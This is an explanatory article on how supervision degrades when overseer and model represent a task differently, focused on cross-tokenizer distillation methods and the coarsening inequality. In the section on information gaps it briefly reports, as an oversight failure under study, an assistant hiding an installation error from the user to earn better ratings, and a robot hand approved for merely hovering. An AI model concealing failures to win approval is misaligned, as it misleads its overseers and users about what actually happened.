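# What supervision loses when overseer and model represent the task differently

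## How a supervision signal depends on shared representations

In machine learning, supervision is feedback from another source about what a model does or what it contains. The source, called an *overseer* here, can be a larger model whose predictions a smaller model copies, a model that scores answers, a set of human labels, or a person reading the output. An overseer's feedback depends on its *representation* of the task, which is the set of units and distinctions it uses to encode the task, such as pieces of text, internal features or concepts. The model in training has its own representation. When feedback in one representation has no exact equivalent in the other, there is a *representation gap*, and the feedback must be converted before the model can learn from it.

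A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are mostly words and pieces of words, rather than as letters. A component called a *tokenizer* cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the model's *vocabulary*. Model families tend to have their own tokenizers, which cut text in different places. In an example from *SimCT* (Sun et al., 2026), one model reads "happy" as hap|py and another reads it as ha|pp|y. Counting letters from the left, the first tokenizer has boundaries at 0, 3 and 5, and the second has them at 0, 2, 4 and 5. They share only the boundaries at 0 and 5, the ends of the word.

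So "happy" is a single *aligned span*, the shortest stretch of text that begins and ends at a token boundary under both tokenizers. *CTPD* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) locates such spans by their start and end positions in the original string, which is the same for both models. A program steps through the two tokenizations together, always advancing whichever one is behind. On "happy" it compares "ha" with "hap", extends the shorter side to "happ", then extends the other to "happy", and the two sides match only when both reach the final "y". If the word were "unhappy" and "un" were a token for both models, there would be a shared boundary after the second letter and two aligned spans. Sun and colleagues prove that no finer division leaves every token whole, because a cut inside a span would have to fall on a boundary of both tokenizers, and by construction there is none.

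### Teachers and students

Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025) point out in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* that joining the tokens end to end gives back the original string, so no text is lost. The models differ in where in the text they make predictions. At each of those points, a language model produces a *next-token distribution*, a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a longer piece of text is the product of the probabilities at each step. One model predicts "happy" in two steps, hap and then py, while the other takes three.

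*Distillation* trains a student model to match the outputs or internal features of a teacher model. The teacher's full output distribution gives the student more information than a correct answer alone, because it also ranks the alternatives. Ordinary distillation uses text from the teacher or a fixed collection, whereas in *on-policy distillation* the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a student that makes a mistake midway through a mathematical solution. The teacher's own solution doesn't contain that mistake, so it doesn't show the student how to continue from it. They trace this concern to older work on imitation, in which a small error rate on the expert's own path could, in the worst case, lead to total error proportional to the square of the number of steps.

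Training needs a number for how far apart the two distributions are. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it):

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all outcomes x, and the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, if the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes the result. It is called forward KL when the teacher's distribution comes first, and this version gives most weight to outcomes to which the teacher assigns high probability. Reverse KL puts the student's distribution first and penalises the student for putting probability where the teacher puts little.

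The formula implicitly requires x to mean the same thing for the teacher and the student. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang et al., 2026) splits this requirement into two conditions, that both distributions range over the same vocabulary and that both models be at the same position in the text. Different tokenizers break both conditions, though less often than the vocabulary overlap suggests. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Hou, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that 86 to 97 percent of the student's tokens lined up one to one with a teacher token in model pairs whose vocabularies overlapped by only 39 to 65 percent.

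### Scores, labels and concepts

Other overseers supply much less than a distribution. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is often a single number for a whole answer. The model being trained is called a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The number commonly comes from a *reward model*, which developers train to predict human judgements. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard idealisation of those judgements. A person compares two courses of behaviour worth G₁ and G₂ and picks the first with probability σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. If the person sees everything that happened, unlimited comparisons determine the worth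 of every course of behaviour up to an added constant. The training algorithm must still determine which tokens or actions a given reward should make more or less likely, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing an input) to recover a property that people have labelled. Fitting a probe does not train the model. Here the labels serve as the overseer, and they are expressed in human concepts.

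Concepts belong to an *ontology*, the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to describe the world. Lang and Forré (2025) define this precisely for a human evaluator in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. The evaluator has a finite list of features, and the ontology assigns each feature a strength for every course of events. The value of those events to the evaluator is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator likes that feature.

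Two ontologies can be incompatible, just as two tokenizers can, but they are less likely to have something in common underneath, as tokenizers have the text string. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) imagines an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, it may predict the world far better, but the new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. In that case, the goal no longer refers to anything until someone translates it into the new model's terms.

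### How feedback fails in conversion

Supervision can lose a distinction that the overseer represents but the model has no unit for. Suppose a French teacher tells a pupil to address the headmistress as *vous* and not as *tu*. Both words translate into English as "you", so the translated correction doesn't show the pupil what to change. Similarly, distillation that compares only tokens common to both vocabularies discards the probability that the teacher gives to any token the student lacks.

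Even an accurate signal can credit the wrong unit if it covers several units at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher splits "happy" into hap and py and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, which makes 0.40 for the word. The student splits it into ha, pp and y and gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, which makes 0.36. The comparison shows that the student should raise the word's probability slightly, but not which of its three predictions is too low. Raising all three by the same factor could match the teacher's 0.40, and so could raising pp alone. According to *SimpleOPD* (2026), there is no unique way to divide one teacher token's log-probability among several student tokens, or to merge several into one. Its method therefore substitutes the student's own score wherever the tokens do not match, so that teacher and student appear to agree there, which avoids misplaced credit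 but discards the teacher's feedback on those tokens.

Feedback can also fit two interpretations equally well. For example, a parent might praise a child for putting away the red cups when every red cup in the house is large. The child may have learned "red" or "large". No amount of the same praise will distinguish the two, but a small red cup would. In work on probes, this is called *aliasing*, and it is hard to detect because both interpretations score perfectly on the data that produced them.

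### The coarsening inequality

The loss from dropped distinctions can be described exactly. *Coarsening* means merging several outcomes into one, which keeps their total probability but erases the differences among them. Applying the same merging to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them, a result called the coarsening inequality.

Take a student that gives three possible continuations the probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and a teacher that gives them (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). They agree about the third and have the other two the wrong way round. The divergence is

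0.1 · ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.3) = −0.18 + 1.08 + 0 ≈ 0.90 nats.

The divergence is the same in either direction because the two distributions differ only by swapping the probabilities of the first two outcomes. If those outcomes are merged, student and teacher both assign 0.7 to the merged outcome and 0.3 to the other, so the divergence is zero. The training loss is then at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the student learns nothing from a correction that was large before the merger.

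How much survives depends on which outcomes merge, as the same two distributions show.

| What merges | Student | Teacher | KL(student ‖ teacher), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.90 |
| First and third | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Second and third | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.55 |
| First and second | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.00 |

The proof consists of writing each probability as the probability of its group times its share within the group. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence splits into two parts:

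KL(fine) = KL(merged) + Σ S(c) · KL(student's shares within c ‖ teacher's shares within c)

Here c runs over the groups and S(c) is the student's total for each. Every term in the sum is zero or more, so the merged divergence cannot exceed the fine one. In the example, the student splits its 0.7 in the ratio 1 to 6 and the teacher splits it 6 to 1. The divergence between those shares is about 1.28 nats, and multiplying it by 0.7 gives the missing 0.90. The merged and fine divergences are equal only when student and teacher divide every group in the same proportions.

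This also applies beyond language models. Csiszár, in *Information Theoretic Methods in Probability and Statistics*, defines divergence in general as the largest value (strictly, the supremum) over all ways of sorting outcomes into finitely many groups, so the inequality follows almost directly from the definition. Ghurye (1968), in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields*, showed that the loss from using a coarser description equals a conditional divergence, extending earlier results of Kullback and Leibler.

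Sun and colleagues state the inequality's limits. It covers adding up probabilities within fixed groups, but not joining two strings and asking the model to score the longer one. It also measures disagreement without showing whether that disagreement is useful to the student. Finding out whether the erased nats would have taught the student anything requires experiments with coarsened teacher signals.

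### Gaps in information and capacity

An overseer with good concepts may still give bad feedback because it has not seen enough. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs graphics drivers through a command line. The installation fails, and the assistant redirects the error message so that the user never sees it. A person comparing two logs prefers the one without errors, so training rewards hiding them. That person knows what a failed installation is and would have rated it lower if the log had shown the error.

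The overseer can instead have more information than the model. In on-policy self-distillation, Song and Zheng explain, the teacher can be a copy of the student that has also received the worked solution. The two share a tokenizer and may even share weights, so they may differ only in the information they have.

Even when teacher and student represent outcomes the same way, the student may lack the capacity to match the teacher. In an illustration from the same survey, both describe outcomes on the same number line, but the teacher's distribution has two separate humps and the student can produce only a single bell curve. Under forward KL, the student's curve spreads over both humps and puts a good deal of probability in the valley between them, while under reverse KL it fits one hump and leaves out the other. Capacity also depends on more than the student's size. Song and Zheng report scaling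 experiments in which, for a student of fixed size and a fixed amount of training text, better teachers helped up to a point and then made the student worse, while a larger training budget changed which teacher was best.

Overseers can also lack the capacity to judge what they see. Lang and Forré describe an evaluator who has the whole of an attempted proof and understands what "correct" means, but cannot tell whether the proof is correct. It helps to distinguish these problems by what would fix them. Showing the user the full log would solve the problem in the driver example, and a more flexible student would solve the one with the two humps. Neither would help de Blanc's agent, which needs a translation.

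Real cases often mix the three. When Sun and colleagues distil a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 2-billion-parameter student with a different tokenizer, a shortfall in the student could come from the tokenizers or from its size, and the final score alone isn't enough to tell which. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré recount, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball, though sometimes it was only in front of the ball. Because the evaluators lacked information about where the hand was, they gave credit to the wrong unit, approving hovering when they meant to approve grasping.

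Even a difference in tokenizers is not purely a difference in units, because it can also give one model more information about the next letter. Minixhofer and colleagues consider a vocabulary of English words and a text that begins with the tokens "Hello" and "Worl". The next letter cannot be d, because the tokenizer would then have produced "World" as one token. A model that reads the same text one letter at a time cannot rule out d this way.

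## Distillation between models with different tokenizers

The KL divergence used in ordinary distillation requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary and to be at the same position in the text. If they use different tokenizers, their vocabularies differ throughout, and their positions differ wherever the token boundaries don't line up.

The difference in vocabulary alone rules out using the divergence. A teacher might produce 50,000 probabilities and a student 32,000, and entry 700 would stand for unrelated pieces of text in the two lists. Padding the shorter list with zeros doesn't help, as Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues explain in *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (2024). The formula divides the teacher's probability by the student's, so the result is infinite wherever the teacher gives a token some probability and the student gives it none. The two vocabularies may also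 overlap little. In one of the paper's teacher-student pairs, the student's tokenizer contained only 30 percent of the teacher's vocabulary.

The difference in positions causes subtler trouble. If the teacher splits "happy" into hap|py and the student splits it into ha|pp|y, they predict from the same preceding text only at the start of the word. And as with "Worl", the teacher's tokens can rule out some continuations even when both models have read the same characters. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives the example prompt "111+11=12". A Llama 3 teacher splits it into five tokens, the last of them 12. The correct next digit is 2, but the teacher will never predict it, because its tokenizer encodes 122 as a single token, never as 12 followed by 2. Suppose the student reads text one *byte* at a time (a byte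 is the basic unit of stored text, and an English letter or a digit takes up one). It has to predict the final 2 separately, and copying the teacher would train it not to.

*Supervised fine-tuning* avoids the problem of mismatched tokenizers by training the student only on text, without the teacher's probabilities. The student uses its own tokenizer and learns to predict the next token in text generated by the teacher or taken from a dataset. A method that uses the teacher's probabilities is worth the extra work only if it performs better than supervised fine-tuning.

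### Matching probabilities by rank

*Universal Logit Distillation* (ULD), the method of Boizard and colleagues, compares the teacher's and student's probabilities by rank, regardless of which tokens they belong to. It sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest, pads the shorter list with zeros, and adds up the absolute differences between entries of the same rank. The student is trained to minimize this sum.

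Sorting the probabilities preserves how confident the teacher is but discards which tokens it is confident about. In the earlier example, the student gave three continuations the probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and the teacher gave them (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Both lists sort to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the ULD distance is zero, although the KL divergence was 0.90 nats. To justify the sorting, Boizard and colleagues assume that all tokens are equally far apart, so that "glad" is no closer to "happy" than "seven" is. The full loss also includes next-token prediction on teacher-generated text, and only that part depends on which token is correct.

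ULD pairs positions by index and stops at the end of the shorter sequence. For "happy", the second comparison pairs the teacher's prediction after "hap" with the student's after "ha". In the third, the student is predicting the final "y" while the teacher is predicting the next word. Each extra token on one side increases the misalignment.

Even so, ULD beat fine-tuning in its first tests. Boizard and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter teachers, Llama 2 Chat and Mistral Instruct, and three students of 350 to 560 million parameters. Averaged over the six pairs, ULD scored higher than fine-tuning on all five tasks, for example 74.3 against 72.0 on the reading-comprehension test SQuAD and 27.1 against 26.1 on summaries of dialogues. In a separate test with one pair, students trained with ULD on half the data did better than students fine-tuned on all of it.

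It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the teacher's knowledge. Boizard and colleagues note that fine-tuning pushes the student towards full confidence in every token, whereas a student that copies a teacher's probability of 0.92 stops at 0.92. They found that ULD reduced overfitting. Softening the targets by a fixed amount, without a teacher, might have a similar effect, but their main comparison doesn't include that control.

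### Merging probabilities over aligned text

*Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (Patiño, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) introduces GOLD (General On-Policy Logit Distillation), which first finds the tokens that are in both vocabularies, even if their ID numbers differ, and compares their probabilities directly. It uses rank matching only for the remaining tokens. So if both models have a token for "awesome!", the student learns the probability the teacher assigns to that token.

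GOLD also uses aligned spans instead of counting. Where one model has several tokens and the other has one, GOLD merges the several into a single position. Suppose the teacher gives "hap" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "py" 0.8. GOLD multiplies every entry in the teacher's first-step distribution by 0.8. This gives "happy" the correct probability, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. But if the teacher also gave the token "sad" 0.3 at the first step, that entry falls to 0.24, even though 0.8 is the probability of "py" after "hap" and is unrelated to "sad". Patiño and colleagues describe the result as exact for the text the student wrote and a reasonable approximation for the alternatives.

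GOLD was tested on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.71. In the table, vocabulary similarity is the number of tokens the student's and teacher's vocabularies share, divided by the number of distinct tokens across both.

| Student | Vocabulary similarity | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
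| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The Gemma student learned almost nothing. With the Llama student, GOLD recovered about 60 percent of the teacher's score and ULD about 10 percent. GOLD also did 20 percent better than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores only the finished answer. The students differ in more than their tokenizers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tokenizer similarity.

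In June 2026, Hugging Face, the company behind GOLD, corrected a fault in the method's alignment. The original program decoded both token sequences into strings and closed a span when the strings were equal. But Llama's tokenizer, unlike Qwen's, puts a marker at the start of every text. The marker decodes to 16 characters, so the strings were never equal and the program merged the whole text into one span. The new version compares byte positions in the original text, where the marker has no length. The Countdown experiment used Llama and Qwen, and Hugging Face didn't report a new score with the correction, so it is hard to know how much the fault affected the 0.42.

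### Learning a translation between hidden states

To compute its probabilities, a language model first turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden state. A final layer called the prediction head then turns that vector into one score per vocabulary entry. *Dual-Space Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sends the teacher's hidden state through the student's head instead of the teacher's own, which produces a distribution over the student's vocabulary.

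The two hidden states usually have different lengths, so a small linear layer, the projector, converts one to the other. It starts out random, and training adjusts it until the converted teacher state predicts the correct next token in the student's tokenization. The student then learns to match the resulting distribution. The method also converts the student's states and passes them through the teacher's head, which is why Zhang and colleagues call it dual-space.

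An attention mechanism lines up the positions. For each student position, it computes a weight for every teacher position, based on how well the two models' vectors for the current and next tokens match. The weights add up to one, and the student's target comes from the weighted average of the teacher's states. When the student is about to predict "pp", for example, the average could draw on the teacher's states for both "hap" and "py". The weights are also learned during training.

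Unlike ULD, this gives the student a full set of alternatives in its own tokens. But a newly trained layer and the student's head compute those probabilities from the teacher's hidden state, so they are not the teacher's own, and the conversion can be wrong. When the tokenizers differ, Zhang and colleagues switch off the loss in the student's space wherever the converted distribution gets the next token wrong. This removes bad conversions, but presumably also some places where the teacher's higher probability for a different word was justified.

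In Zhang and colleagues' main test, the teacher was Mistral 7B and the student was TinyLLaMA, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They measured how much the student's answers overlapped with human-written ones across five sets of instructions. Dual-space distillation scored 27.0, against 21.7 for fine-tuning, 20.6 for ULD and 29.9 for the teacher. MinED, an earlier method that pairs each student token with the teacher token spelled most like it, scored 21.8. With Qwen1.5 as the teacher and a much smaller student, GPT-2 with 120 million parameters, the gain over fine-tuning was smaller, from 16.6 to 18.0. Zhang and colleagues tried several divergences with their own method and reported the best one in these comparisons, which somewhat overstates its advantage.

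Much of the improvement may have little to do with tokenizers. When the teacher was LLaMA 2 7B, which shares TinyLLaMA's vocabulary, dual-space distillation raised the score from 23.3 to 26.7 with the same divergence. A simulation by Zhang and colleagues suggests why. They trained one set of two-dimensional vectors to produce the same probabilities as another, fixed set. The KL divergence levelled off well above zero when the two sets used different heads, but came much closer to zero when they shared one. So there can be a representation gap between the hidden states of a teacher and student even when every token matches.

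In most cases the method still did slightly worse across different tokenizers than with a shared one, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in aligning the tokens. In *DWA-KD*, Vu, Pham and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weaknesses of cross-tokenizer methods in general, and add a more elaborate alignment that can stretch one sequence to match the other. The method has done worse in independent tests. Minixhofer and colleagues replaced the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 3B with Qwen2's and retrained the model on the new tokens. With dual-space distillation, the model averaged 51.1 over seven benchmarks, compared with 55.7 with fine-tuning alone.

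### One probability per span

Minixhofer and colleagues' own method, *approximate likelihood matching* (ALM), compares only the probability that each model gives to the text in front of it. Take the same teacher as before, with 0.5 for hap and 0.8 for py, and suppose that the student gives ha, pp and y probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Then

teacher: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

student: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18

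log gap: ln(0.40/0.18) ≈ 0.80.

The gap is positive, so the student should make "happy" more likely, but the gap doesn't determine which words should become less likely. If the only other possible words were "glad" and "sad", two teachers could agree about "happy" and disagree about the other two.

| | happy | glad | sad | Log gap on "happy" | Full KL from student, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
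| Student | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 | | |
| Teacher A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Teacher B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Teacher A would train the student to produce "glad" more often and "sad" almost never, and teacher B would do the opposite. If the student receives only the 0.80, it gets the same feedback from both.

ALM turns the two probabilities into a loss by treating the span as a choice between two outcomes, the text that actually occurs and everything else. In the example, that makes

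0.40 · ln(0.40/0.18) + 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.82) = 0.32 − 0.19 ≈ 0.13 nats,

about a third of the full 0.38. This is the coarsening of the previous section taken to its limit, with every alternative merged into one. The loss can therefore never exceed the full divergence. (The paper's main text calls it an upper bound, but the proof in its appendix correctly makes it a lower bound.)

The merger is this severe because a span can contain any number of tokens, which makes the list of alternatives to it infinite. As a result, the student receives only one number for each span, whereas a teacher with the same tokenizer would supply tens of thousands at every token. Minixhofer and colleagues sometimes compensate by also training the student's hidden states to resemble the teacher's at the ends of spans. This helped when they converted a model to bytes but slightly hurt when they converted one to another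 ordinary tokenizer.

They also correct for the fact that a token can carry information about the text after it. For example, the token "Worl" implies that the next letter is not "d". To make the two models' probabilities comparable, they multiply the probability of a span by the probability that the next token begins with a space or another boundary. In a short training run that moved Gemma 2 2B to Qwen2's tokenizer, the correction raised the average score from 54.1 to 55.5. Nearly all of the gain came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like length and format. The score there rose from 46.7 to 58.0.

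In the main experiment, the teacher and the student are the same model, except that the student has a new tokenizer. The two don't differ in size or in what they have learned, so the results are unusually clean evidence of the tokenizer's effect. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 59.3 over seven benchmarks with its original tokenizer. With Qwen2's tokenizer, it scored 58.6 using ALM, 57.3 using MinED and 55.7 using fine-tuning. Moving the model to single bytes was much more damaging. ALM reached 52.0 on its own and 53.5 combined with fine-tuning, against 52.6 for fine-tuning alone. The move to bytes also shrinks the model, since 256 bytes need far fewer parameters than a full vocabulary, so the loss isn't all due to the change of units.

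The gains were smaller when the student was a different model. Minixhofer and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model into Gemma 2 2B. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the student scored 67.2 with fine-tuning alone and 70.2 with ALM and fine-tuning combined. On the harder MATH benchmark, it scored 36.2 and 36.4, a difference well within the margin of error. With MinED or dual-space distillation, it scored slightly lower than with fine-tuning on both tests.

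### Scoring the student's tokens exactly

The teacher does assign probabilities to "glad" and "sad", and in principle one can use them to work out probabilities for the student's tokens. Phan and colleagues define the quantity to compute as the probability that text generated by the teacher, when cut with the student's tokenizer, begins with a given sequence of student tokens. They show how to calculate this probability for tokenizers built by *byte-pair encoding*, the most common kind. Such a tokenizer starts with single bytes and adds tokens one at a time, each made by joining two earlier ones. To cut a text, it applies these joins in the order they were added.

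The easy case is a student whose vocabulary is the first part of the teacher's list. Suppose the teacher has the tokens a, b, ab and aba, and the student has only a, b and ab. The student's tokens begin with a|ab if the teacher's begin with either a|ab or a|aba, because the student splits aba into ab and a. Adding the teacher's probabilities for these two beginnings gives the exact probability for the student. In the arithmetic example, the same sum would count the teacher's token 122 as a 12 followed by a 2, so its probability would go to the correct digit. The calculation takes a fixed number of runs of the teacher per token and gives probabilities for the student's whole vocabulary without merging or guessing anything.

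For two arbitrary vocabularies, the calculation goes down to bytes and then back up to the student's tokens, and the way up is the hard part. Let the teacher now read single letters while the student has a, b, ab and aba. The student cuts the text "aab" as a|ab, but if another a follows, it will usually cut a|aba instead, so the probability of "aaba" has to come off. If the letter after that is b, however, the new a joins with the b, and the student cuts a|ab|ab after all. So the probability of "aabab" goes back on:

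P(a|ab) = P(aab) − P(aaba) + P(aabab).

Each further token in the student's list can split terms like these again. In the worst case, the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of joins, and real vocabularies have tens of thousands of joins. Phan and colleagues therefore also offer an approximation that follows only the most likely continuations. It came close to the true probabilities in a check where those were known, but it takes about half a second to compute the probability of a single token.

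The computation required limited them to five tokens per position: the correct one, the one the student rated most likely and three other candidates. They scored 7,500 GSM8K problems in advance with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and used the results to train Gemma 2 2B. The student started at 52.3, and fine-tuning alone lowered its score to 47.9. ALM with fine-tuning reached 53.5, and the new method with fine-tuning reached 55.6. Phan and colleagues describe ALM as close to a special case of their approach that uses only the correct token, so the two-point difference roughly indicates how much a few alternative tokens help. The teacher scored 88.4, so most of its ability still didn't transfer.

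The exact version can also be used to shrink a small model's vocabulary, which saves memory. Phan and colleagues cut Qwen2.5-1.5B from about 152,000 tokens to 32,000, which reduced its memory by 12 percent, and distilled larger Qwen models into it. With the exact version, it scored 63.0 on GSM8K, compared with 61.1 with ALM and 54.0 with fine-tuning. A student that had the same training but kept its full vocabulary scored 63.2, so the smaller vocabulary barely lowered the score. With 16,000 tokens, ALM scored slightly higher than the exact version, at 60.4 to 59.7.

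### Meeting at the level of bytes

If converting token predictions to bytes takes little computation and converting them back takes a lot, one option is to compare the models' predictions at the byte level. Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, convert the teacher's predictions to bytes and give the student a temporary second head that predicts bytes. Both models then have probabilities over the same 256 outcomes, so the ordinary KL divergence applies. After training, the researchers remove the extra head, and the student goes back to producing tokens.

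They considered rebuilding the student's token probabilities from the bytes but rejected the idea because it would mean computing 30,000 to 250,000 probabilities at each position, and small errors in the byte probabilities would multiply along each token. Converting to bytes also needs an approximation, though a good one, and took about two days on four graphics cards for their main training set.

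This keeps the teacher's alternatives, spelled out letter by letter, but loses information on the student's side. The byte head predicts up to ten bytes of the next token at once, so any bytes after the tenth get no feedback. Unlike the teacher's, the student's probability for each letter also doesn't depend on the letters before it in the token. Once "hap" has appeared, the teacher can be almost certain that another p follows, but the student has to predict the fourth letter from the preceding words alone, while still allowing for "glad". Singh and colleagues suggest that a head able to follow the sequence of bytes would do better.

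The teacher's part in training was also modest. In the final settings, divergence from the teacher had a weight of 0.1, the lowest value tried, compared with 1.0 for plain next-byte prediction.

They compared their method with the others by repeating Minixhofer and colleagues' experiments. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B after the switch to Qwen2's tokenizer, with the best of the five methods in bold. The first six benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and AGIEval has separate English and Chinese parts.

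| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuning | Dual-space | MinED | ALM + fine-tuning | Byte-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | 75.5 | 74.5 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 75.5 | **75.7** |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.7 | 41.9 | 28.8 | 42.6 | **45.8** | 43.3 |
| BoolQ | 78.4 | 76.5 | 71.8 | 78.7 | **79.4** | 77.3 |
| MMLU | 60.5 | 57.1 | 50.5 | 58.2 | **58.9** | 58.3 |
| AGIEval (English) | 35.3 | 30.5 | 26.1 | 34.7 | **36.6** | 32.0 |
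| AGIEval (Chinese) | 42.9 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 35.3 | **36.0** |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 26.7 | 28.1 | **62.8** | 58.5 | 30.6 |

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that no method, including their own, wins on every benchmark. When they moved the same model to bytes, four methods each led on at least one test, and all of them scored far below the original model. When they distilled the 8-billion-parameter mathematics model into Gemma 2 2B, the byte-level method came first on GSM8K with 62.6, ahead of ALM's 61.6 and fine-tuning's 59.3, but each score has a standard error of about 1.3. Fine-tuning came first on MATH. They conclude that distillation across tokenizers is still an open problem.

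The largest difference in the table is on IFEval, where MinED and ALM preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions and the byte-level method preserved less than half. Singh and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the byte-level objective, but their training set-up must also have contributed. Fine-tuning alone scored 26.7 in their experiments, whereas Minixhofer and colleagues got 65.6 by fine-tuning the same model for the same new tokenizer. This 39-point gap between two versions of the baseline is larger than the gap between any two methods in the table, so we can't determine which method is best by comparing scores from different papers.

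## How much teacher feedback a tokenizer mismatch costs

The simplest way to distil across tokenizers is to use the teacher's feedback only where student and teacher tokens match, and discard the rest. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether the discarded feedback is worth recovering. Their dispute is mainly about on-policy distillation.

### Adding aligned spans to the shared vocabulary

*SimCT* starts from a baseline that compares teacher and student only on the tokens their vocabularies share. It adds the aligned spans in the student's response, such as "happy" in the earlier example, to those tokens. Both models then score the same list of candidates at each position, and the loss is the reverse KL divergence between the two sets of scores.

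The score of a shared token is its probability. A span takes several steps, so multiplying its probabilities would penalise it for having more tokens. SimCT instead averages the log-probabilities over the k tokens that the model needs for the span:

score(span) = exp( (1/k) · Σ ln p(token) )

It then divides every score by the total, so that the scores add up to one.

Because k differs between the models, averaging can reverse the feedback. For example, the earlier teacher gives hap 0.5 and py 0.8, while a student might give ha 0.9, pp 0.5 and y 0.8. In this example, the only alternative is the shared token "sad", which gets the remaining probability.

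| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "happy" | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Score after averaging | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Probability of "sad" | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Final share of "happy" | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The student should make "happy" more likely, but the final shares train it to make the word less likely. Averaging still helped in practice. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Gemma 2 2B as the student, the mean score on four benchmarks was 32.8 with per-token averaging, 32.2 with per-byte averaging and 32.0 without averaging.

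Aligned spans are the finest units that leave every token whole in both models, but that doesn't prove such fine units are useful for training. To test whether they are, Sun and colleagues merged neighbouring spans, added up their probabilities and measured how much KL divergence disappeared. The student tended to improve less when merging removed more divergence. So at least some of the nats lost under the coarsening inequality would have been useful for training the student.

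For the main comparison, they fine-tuned each student on 10,000 solutions written by its teacher. They started every method from the resulting model and repeated each run with five random seeds. The scores are averages over two mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Teacher and student | After fine-tuning | Shared tokens only | Best earlier method | SimCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 2B | 30.94 | 31.12 | 32.00 | 32.80 |
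| Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini | 51.30 | 52.02 | 53.90 | 55.06 |
| Phi-4-mini, Gemma 2 2B | 31.11 | 31.49 | 32.07 | 32.58 |

SimCT beat the baseline by 1.1 to 3.0 points, but part of that gain may come from a safeguard that only SimCT has. Dividing the candidates' scores by the total probability the teacher gives them inflates the scores when that total is small. SimCT skips the 1.13 percent of positions where the division would more than double the scores.

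Across about 264,000 positions, shared tokens accounted for 95.6 percent of the teacher's probability, and adding spans raised this to 99.5 percent. But larger increases in coverage did not bring larger improvements. Qwen and Phi improved the most, even though shared tokens already covered 99.3 percent for that pair. Phi and Gemma had the most coverage to recover, going from 94.0 to 99.4 percent, but improved the least. Phi-4-mini may have improved more because it is a stronger student than Gemma 2 2B.

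Some spans were much more useful than others. In one experiment, numbers, code and operators made up 37 percent of the spans, and training on these alone produced 83 percent of SimCT's gain over the baseline. Training on the same number of random spans produced 66 percent of the gain, and training on the same number of spans of word pieces and formatting produced 45 percent.

To measure more directly how much a mismatch hurts the student, Sun and colleagues took two models with the same tokenizer and treated part of the vocabulary as if it weren't shared. With the full vocabulary shared, the student scored 52.89.

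| Vocabulary treated as shared | Shared tokens only | SimCT | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 48.68 | 52.12 | 82% |
| 70% | 47.53 | 51.67 | 77% |
| 55% | 46.57 | 51.28 | 75% |

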